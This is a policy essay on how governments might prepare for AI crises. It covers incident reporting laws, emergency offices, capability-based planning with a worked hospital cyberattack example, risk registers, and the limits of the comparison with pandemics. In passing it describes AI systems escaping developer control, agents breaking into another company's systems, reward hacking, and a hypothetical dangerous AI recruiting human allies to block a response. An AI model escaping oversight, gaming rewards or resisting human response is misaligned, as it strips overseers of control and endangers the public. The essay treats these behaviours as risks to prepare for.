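More jurisdictions are requiring AI incident reporting. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's reporting duties took effect in January 2026 and the European Union's in August, and that New York's will follow in January 2027. The Future Society (2026) reports on expert talks in Athens about the institutions countries would need to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents, building on the OECD's work on monitoring and reporting them.

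A report is useful only if the agency that receives it can work out the cause and contain the damage. Mengesha and colleagues argue that lawmakers haven't specified this part of the agency's job. The agency may also have no one to read the report. The White House pandemic office, for example, had no staff for about a year.

### Who would take charge

Wasil and colleagues want an AI emergency office, modelled on the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), to forecast dangerous AI abilities and write response plans. In their loss-of-control scenario, they want the government to stop work on the model within 48 hours, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts. After that, they think the government would probably take over the most dangerous research and seek an agreement with China.

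Such an office could prevent a repeat of March 2020, when the White House switched lead agencies during the emergency. But without stronger legal protection, it could lose its staff as OPPR did. It would also need legal power to stop a company's work. The FRONTIER Act would provide that power, but Congress hasn't passed the act.

Chatham House wants emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, subject to court oversight and strict transparency rules. Automatic activation would help with a different failure of 2020, when White House staff set out options for slowing the virus and the president waited weeks to act. People could still dispute whether the conditions had been met, and a badly chosen trigger could shut down a harmless system. Governments can also lose powers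 by using them in unpopular ways, as American health officials did after COVID-19.

Some of Chatham House's proposals depend less on officials. Developers could build in "circuit breakers", which block certain dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which stop a system altogether. These would work even if a government office were unstaffed, but only on copies that the developer still controls.

Chatham House would also give national AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, because they already have technical staff and agreements with companies. It acknowledges that politicians would have to secure the institutes' funding. That is a demanding condition in the United States, where the AI centre has a small budget.

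### Agreed contacts, draft treaties and drills

In a crisis, a hospital might expect a cloud provider to cut off an attacker while the provider waits for a court order. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" to expose such misunderstandings early:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they would commit.
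3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. The participants rehearse, and the panel updates the scenarios in light of the results.

Participants wouldn't have to agree on how likely any scenario is. Mengesha thinks this matters because, in experiments based on climate negotiations, groups no longer contributed enough to avert a disaster when they didn't know how much was needed. Companies that disagree about the danger of a model can still tell one another what they would do if it escaped.

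The registry borrows from the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report possible health emergencies within a set time. Mengesha concedes that many countries still lack the capacity to follow those rules properly, and sees this as a reason to start building similar capacity for AI early.

To discourage empty promises, the government could give companies with good plans easier access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. These incentives might keep companies' plans up to date, but they wouldn't fund the public authority's staff.

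Mengesha explains that money would be hard to protect because the benefits of being ready are spread across society, while a few organisations bear the costs. Without steady funding, monitoring systems turn into occasional check-ins that give no useful warning. Funding can shrink slowly and quietly. After inflation, America's preparedness grants have lost more than half their value since 2003.

Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before international crises happen. In 2016, countries adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A text drafted years earlier helped them move quickly once they had the political will. Governments could also set up emergency lines between senior officials and rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI institutes.

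Draft agreements are easy to maintain and might have saved time after COVID-19, when negotiations on a pandemic treaty began from scratch. They wouldn't have removed the main obstacle, which is disagreement over what countries should receive for sharing virus samples. Teams of allies would be easier to form than teams that included China, but they would have less access to Chinese models.

Almost everyone who writes about AI emergencies recommends exercises. Wasil and colleagues want regular drills to test whether warnings reach the right people. Drills would also give officials practice with an unfamiliar threat. But like the American pandemic exercise of 2019, they would do little good unless someone had the authority to fix the problems they revealed.

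### Planning for abilities instead of predictions

Britain had prepared for an influenza pandemic, but the one that came was caused by a coronavirus. Planners could make the same mistake with AI if they prepare for only one vivid scenario. *Capability-based planning*, which defence planners have used for decades, means building abilities that would help in many possible emergencies, not just the most likely one. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

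The method has five steps:

1. For each kind of crisis, planners choose three two-way distinctions. For cyberattacks, someone either intends the harm or doesn't, a few actors or many have access to the AI, and the AI either acts on its own or waits for human approval. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and planners look for a scenario to fit each.
2. They list what a government might need to do. Each ability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" and "deployment", meaning cutting off an AI system that is already in use.
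3. For each ability in each scenario, they answer three yes-or-no questions, or *gates*. Does the scenario call for it? Could a competent government do it without special preparation? Would the response fail without it?
4. They score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 (low) to 3 (high).
5. They apply a decision rule, which depends on what the government cares about most.

Covering every combination makes it harder for planners to fill the list of scenarios with one favoured threat. Terrorism featured in 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier American list of emergency capabilities. Planners still have to choose the distinctions that define the combinations, and a different team might choose others.

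### An example: a cyberattack on hospitals

Suppose criminals use a widely available AI agent to break into hospital networks and lock patient records. The agent chooses each new target itself. In the terms above, the harm is intended, many people have access to the AI, and it acts on its own. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Ability | Does the scenario call for it? | Possible without special preparation? | Would the response fail without it? | Effectiveness | Side effects |
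|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate hospitals, police and cyber agencies | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Make the AI company cut off the agent | Yes | No | No | 3 | 2 |
| Restore records from backups | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Shut down cloud services across the country | Yes | No | No | 2 | 3 |

Coordination is rated as not possible without preparation because of the 2017 WannaCry attack. According to Chatham House, more than a third of the organisations that run England's public hospitals found locked files, and some others shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them early enough.

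Different rules then favour different abilities:

| What the government wants | Required scores | Abilities that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Help without serious side effects | Effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | Coordinate, cut off, restore |
| A decisive effect | Effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | Cut off |
| No harm to third parties | Effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | Coordinate, restore |
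| No fatal gaps | Response would fail without it, effectiveness at least 2 | Coordinate, restore |

Planners would repeat this for the other cyberattack scenarios and count how often each ability qualifies. If the criminals had downloaded the model and were running it on their own computers, for example, the company couldn't cut off their access, so the effectiveness score for that ability would fall to 1. An ability that qualifies often but requires preparation is a good candidate for spending now.

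### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method only on a small scale. They rated 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of using a panel of outside experts. A full version would pair each of the 65 abilities with each of 28 scenarios, making 1,820 pairs, and one complete set of ratings could require up to 9,100 answers.

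In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If a larger study confirmed this, governments could start improving coordination before agreeing on which AI risks are most likely. Coordination seems to help in most crises, but usually not enough to end them. When the rule required a decisive effect, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed system.

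The agreement between rules is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because four of the five require the same minimum effectiveness score and so were likely to favour some of the same abilities. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the specific ranking tentative.

Another tentative result is that in some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities would each be essential to the response. A government that paid for only half of them might get very little for its money, so the usual practice of funding preparedness in pieces may suit this risk poorly.

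As inexpensive first steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which officials, companies and allies already have working contacts. Someone also needs to be responsible for the method. Britain's Cabinet Office led a 2026 review of 23 national response capabilities, but no body is responsible for working out what government departments would need in an AI crisis. Unless someone revised the scenarios, they would go out of date, as the American ones from the 2000s did.

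### How Britain's risk register can leave out AI catastrophe

Most governments still start by estimating how likely each disaster is. Britain does this in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year.

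The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, because they can change quickly, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Since 2023 the Cabinet Office has assessed non-malicious risks, such as accidents and floods, over five years. The two-year limit covered the whole public register under the 2019 method, which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* examined.

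Either window can exclude a serious risk. Suppose that no model will be able to escape human control for six years, and that the first one that can will have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability of that catastrophe over the next five years is zero, so the risk gets no priority, even if preparing for it would take six years. A five-year window would include dangerous models if they arrived sooner. Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records that a member of the House of Lords asked about the five-year limit in January 2023, and that the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, confirmed that the main focus was the next five years.

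A minimum likelihood, by contrast, excludes any less likely event, however many people it would kill. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that killed all of Britain's roughly 70 million people would have an expected loss of 700 deaths a year. Some forecasts put the likelihood of AI catastrophe well above that yearly chance, but expert forecasts about AI differ by orders of magnitude, and officials have to choose an estimate.

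Two other rules may matter more. Officials plan for each risk using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. They also classify AI as a *chronic* risk, a long-term problem like climate change, while the register covers only *acute* risks, sudden events that need an emergency response. Officials must consider how AI could make acute risks worse, so the hospital attack would count as a cyberattack, but a model that escapes its developer's control has no obvious place in this scheme. The register's latest edition, published in July 2026, added attacks on water and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

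Hilton had earlier made a similar criticism in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, telling a Lords committee that Britain was probably badly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (House of Lords, 2021), found a bias against unlikely disasters with severe effects and recommended general resilience over trying to forecast individual risks.

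The government can reply that it already plans this way to some extent. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the assessment isn't meant to include every risk, and that its scenarios should help officials prepare for consequences that many disasters share. That is a sensible use of limited money, because hospitals need backup power and paper records whatever causes a computer failure. But with general preparation alone, officials wouldn't know which company to call about an escaped model or have the power to shut it down.

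### How many countries are ready

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, compares the readiness of 24 countries. Researchers from Renmin University and Cambridge led the work.

The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used public documents available by 31 August 2026 and counted actions such as exercises and enforcement only if they had happened since the start of 2024. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers on each. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

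| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating AI standards | 16 |
| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 |

Countries have made more progress on standards and monitoring than on telling one another about problems. The last row combines several activities, including membership in international emergency networks, so it doesn't show how many countries have run a joint AI exercise. The World Internet Conference recommends learning from public health, where the World Health Organization ran a multinational outbreak exercise in April 2026.

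The researchers chose countries for the survey partly because information on them was available, and they counted a missing document as a "no", which may understate the readiness of secretive governments. They also warn against treating the results as a ranking. The United States ranked first in the world for pandemic preparedness in 2019 and then did badly against COVID-19, which suggests another reason for caution. The AI survey covers records of action as well as written rules, which is an improvement, but no country has yet faced an emergency that would test the scores.

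### Whether response plans take effort from prevention

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe would put nearly all effort into prevention. A plan for responding after a superhuman system escapes may be worthless, and having one could make companies and ministers feel safer than they are. Mengesha lists false confidence among the dangers of a response registry.

Mengesha agrees that prevention should come first for the very worst risks, but argues that more work on response may now achieve more per dollar because so few people have worked on it. Prevention will also sometimes fail. If safeguards have a 99 percent chance of stopping each dangerous failure, independently of the others, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of a hundred failures will get through.

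That reply works well for the hospital attack, which a country could survive and learn from. It is weaker for stolen weights or an uncontrollable model, where Wasil and colleagues themselves expect response to achieve little. Some measures help with both prevention and response, including inspectors inside AI companies and a clear way to reach the president. Others compete for the same staff. If the American AI centre has to run exercises with its current $10 million, the specialists who test models for danger will have less time for testing.

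## Where the comparison between pandemics and AI breaks down

By mid-2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, AI safety researchers were arguing about prevention and response. Victoria Krakovna had suggested that the pandemic was a bad sign for how governments would handle AI, and other researchers replied to her post. They made several predictions, some of which can now be checked.

### The 2020 exchange

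Krakovna was writing about *slow takeoff*, in which AI transforms the world over years rather than suddenly. Paul Christiano had defined it as world economic output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Slow takeoff sounds safer because people would have time to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem.

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna argued that governments had wasted the same advantages before COVID-19. For example, they had learned from SARS but didn't apply the lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed COVID-19 as no worse than flu. She expected that with AI, similarly, people who dismiss the risk would look prudent and those who want early action would seem to be panicking.

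Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, thought AI would be easier to handle for three reasons:

- **Fewer surprises.** COVID-19 brought unfamiliar problems, such as a mask shortage in every country at once. Shah expected the causes of *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, to stay much the same as systems became more powerful. Two years before the point of no return, researchers would already know most of what they had to solve.
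- **More time.** Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19. That was too slow for a virus, but Shah expected AI to leave several years.
- **Prevention.** People can decide not to deploy a dangerous AI system. They can't stop new diseases from appearing, so they have to limit the damage.

Another reader objected that governments had failed at problems that experts understood well before 2020. Shah agreed that unfamiliar problems couldn't explain the failure, but still thought that AI would leave more time and more scope for prevention. Krakovna replied that governments can also prevent some pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah accepted that this would make pandemics less likely but doubted that it could eliminate them.

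Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had long written about AI risk, was more pessimistic than either of them. He predicted that AI risk would become politicised and that a dangerous AI would easily find humans to help it block an effective response.

### How the predictions have held up

Shah seems to have been partly right about surprises. One of his examples was an AI system that played a boat-racing game and sometimes circled to collect turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it is still a problem. Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's board, discussed it in a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He expects fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, meaning AI much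 better than people at almost everything, under control. He hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves while progress is accelerating, which would mean that the most important work happens at the last minute rather than two years ahead.

Understanding a problem early doesn't guarantee that anyone will deal with it. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues described a model escaping human control. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

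Governments have had some of the time that Shah expected, but they have acted slowly. Three years after President Biden's executive order on AI, no federal law requires developers to test frontier models, whereas Congress passed its first COVID-19 law within days of the bill's introduction. Shah had warned that AI might never create the sense of crisis that made governments act on COVID-19.

Forecasters disagree about how much time is left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything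 from 1.3 to 3 times that rate is plausible. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects it to take longer. He doubts that AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and data could keep accelerating their own improvement for long. He debated this with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, on Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

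| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three by November 2027, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
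| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median date of 2040 |

The forecasts matter a lot for institutions that take years to build. Suppose Congress created an AI emergency office at the start of 2027 and it took two years to become useful. The chance that it would be ready before AI surpassed every human expert is about 80 percent on Erdil's forecast and less than 50 percent on Kokotajlo's.

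The forecasts also affect which part of the pandemic is relevant. Krakovna thought a takeoff lasting years would be more like the years of neglect before 2020, and one lasting months would be more like the response in 2020. If Lifland and colleagues are right, governments should worry more about repeating the mistakes of early 2020, when taking two months to respond was too slow.

Shah's point about prevention is still correct in principle, since nobody has to build superintelligence, but prevention now depends on rival companies and countries. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and withheld it for safety reasons, someone might steal it or the techniques behind it. President Trump opposes slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China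 if a global treaty may be necessary.

Dai's prediction about politics has come only partly true. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a large partisan gap in how seriously Americans take the risks. But the progressive polling project Navigator found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most people in both parties want more regulation.

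| Share who agree | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator Research, October) | 74% | 56% | 61% |

The wealthy opponents of AI regulation are mostly investors and executives with ordinary commercial motives. There is no sign yet of a dangerous AI recruiting allies.

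### No historical frequency

Researchers can estimate pandemic risk from the record of past pandemics, and most of their estimates for one as bad as COVID-19 fall between 1 and 4 percent a year. AI researchers have no past AI catastrophes on which to base an estimate. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, one participant thought most prominent researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 to 10 percent, while another put the chance of AI ending civilisation at about 75 percent.

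Estimates have not converged since then. Christiano told Patel that the risk of AI taking over within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. On these estimates, AI catastrophe is not a low-probability risk.

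Critics can reply that people who expect catastrophe are more likely to go into AI safety. A later forum post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, makes this point and adds that people who build AI tend to be too optimistic. Neither group can prove its case by pointing to the lack of catastrophes so far, because systems that can't take over are weak evidence about systems that might be able to.

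Forecasts can also change faster than governments can plan. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, before 2029. By November he thought one would probably arrive in 2027. He had a good reason to change his mind, but a department that budgets more than a year ahead can't easily adjust its plans that quickly.

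The lack of a record of AI disasters probably makes governments more likely to neglect the risk. A 10 percent yearly risk would give a president a strong reason to act, since the disaster might well happen before the next election. But the president would have to believe the estimate, and could easily find an expert with a much lower one.

### An industry with money to spend

Pandemic preparedness mostly involves buying products, so the companies that sell them lobby for larger budgets. AI policy also involves restricting companies with large revenues, and some of their executives and investors spend heavily to prevent the restrictions.

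Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

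More than a quarter of this went to a single Democratic primary in New York. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, put the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

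The networks were more cautious after that. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost despite their $4.8 million in support. Her Democratic opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost, so the results may partly reflect a bad year for the party. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

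Political spending may influence legislators who want to avoid becoming a target, even if it doesn't decide many elections. But it can fail even when no organised group opposes it, as the Bankman-Fried brothers' campaign for pandemic funding did.

Industry opposition makes AI rules more likely to be neglected if they would slow companies down or cost them a lot. But the government can require AI companies to pay for their own tests and audits, so Congress doesn't have to fund that work every year, as it does with pandemic grants. It still has to pay the officials who read the results.

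### A public that is already worried

Americans are worried about AI before any catastrophe has happened. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported a September survey in which 73 percent were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The following month, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it was moving too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

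This makes it harder for politicians to ignore AI altogether. Support for regulation is also growing. Navigator Research found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more of it, up six points since December 2025, while 12 percent wanted less. Few people think either party would handle AI better, so both could gain by winning voters' trust.

But public concern doesn't always become political pressure. Most Americans also wanted more disaster prevention in 2021, while Congress was cutting the money for pandemic preparedness. Navigator Research found that AI is still a lower priority than inflation and the economy. People who tell pollsters they worry about human survival may worry much more about losing their jobs.

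Politicians can also respond to public anger about AI without making a catastrophe less likely. On election night in November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes may protect a town's water or electricity bills, but they won't help the government notice that a model has escaped its developer's control. Politicians therefore seem less likely to neglect AI in general than to neglect pandemics, but they may still pay little attention to the least visible kinds of preparation.

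### Warnings from the companies themselves

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build it, whereas a virus has no manufacturer to warn the public. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that government regulation can catch up. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out what he thinks AI legislation should include. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197* that Amodei's piece also describes steps the company has already taken on its own.

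AI companies' warnings about AI deserve some weight because companies rarely ask governments to slow down their main business, and because these companies know more about their unreleased models than anyone outside. But a warning that AI could overthrow governments also advertises the technology's power, and a company may favour rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Companies that keep building what they warn about also make it easier for sceptics to dismiss the danger.

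On balance, AI companies' warnings probably make neglect less likely. They get far more publicity than most public health experts' warnings did before 2020, and officials can't easily claim that nobody in the industry saw a problem coming. The warnings do less to help officials agree on a remedy, because the companies fund opposing sides in elections and support different laws.

### Why there might be no second attempt

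Most reforms in American pandemic policy came after something had gone wrong. Congress, the courts and the health agencies all survived COVID-19 and could learn from it, but an AI catastrophe might not leave anyone able to do so. If AI systems took control, people might have no way to remove them, and Christiano thinks it would be hard for humanity to recover.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* suggests planning for a middling outcome, because most crises end that way. A commenter replied that this is poor advice if humanity dies in the middling outcome too. Past crises can't settle the disagreement, because people can only study the ones that humanity survived.

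Small failures may prepare governments less well for AI than for pandemics, because a more capable AI might fail in a way that earlier accidents didn't suggest. Krakovna later became a little more hopeful that accidents with less capable AI could give institutions enough practice to prevent a larger failure, because she thought governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. But Omicron was another version of a virus they already knew. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem friendly.

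Governments would get no second chance after the most extreme disasters, which makes neglect of these risks both more likely and more harmful. Governments that usually reform after a disaster would have to act on near misses instead, which create less pressure to reform. This argument doesn't apply to smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on hospitals.

### The case for resilience

Some researchers think this debate gives too much attention to superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will limit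 how fast it changes society. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs would still need years of clinical trials unless testing also became faster.

They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, and say that some of the industry's harshest critics assume the same. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them.

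Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but they doubt the usual evidence for it. Most tests use tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on those tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues asked frontier agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This result is a useful check on forecasts like those of Lifland and colleagues, but it shows only what the tested agents could do, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

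They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on making models safe or restricting access. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence and want to make it central. Backup systems in hospitals would be one example.

Resilience is the part of AI policy that most resembles pandemic preparedness. It often needs public money, its benefits are spread across society, and few people notice when it works. AI companies have little reason to pay for a hospital's backups. Governments are therefore likely to neglect resilience for the same reasons they neglect pandemic preparedness, even if they regulate AI companies strictly.

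Backups probably won't help much against the kind of AI Christiano fears, one that can overthrow a government, but they would still help against criminals who use less capable systems. If Erdil is right about timing, a hospital that improves its defences in 2027 could benefit for many years before full automation. Lifland and colleagues think there may be only a year before AI research no longer needs people, so they see an industry-wide pause and an international agreement as more urgent.
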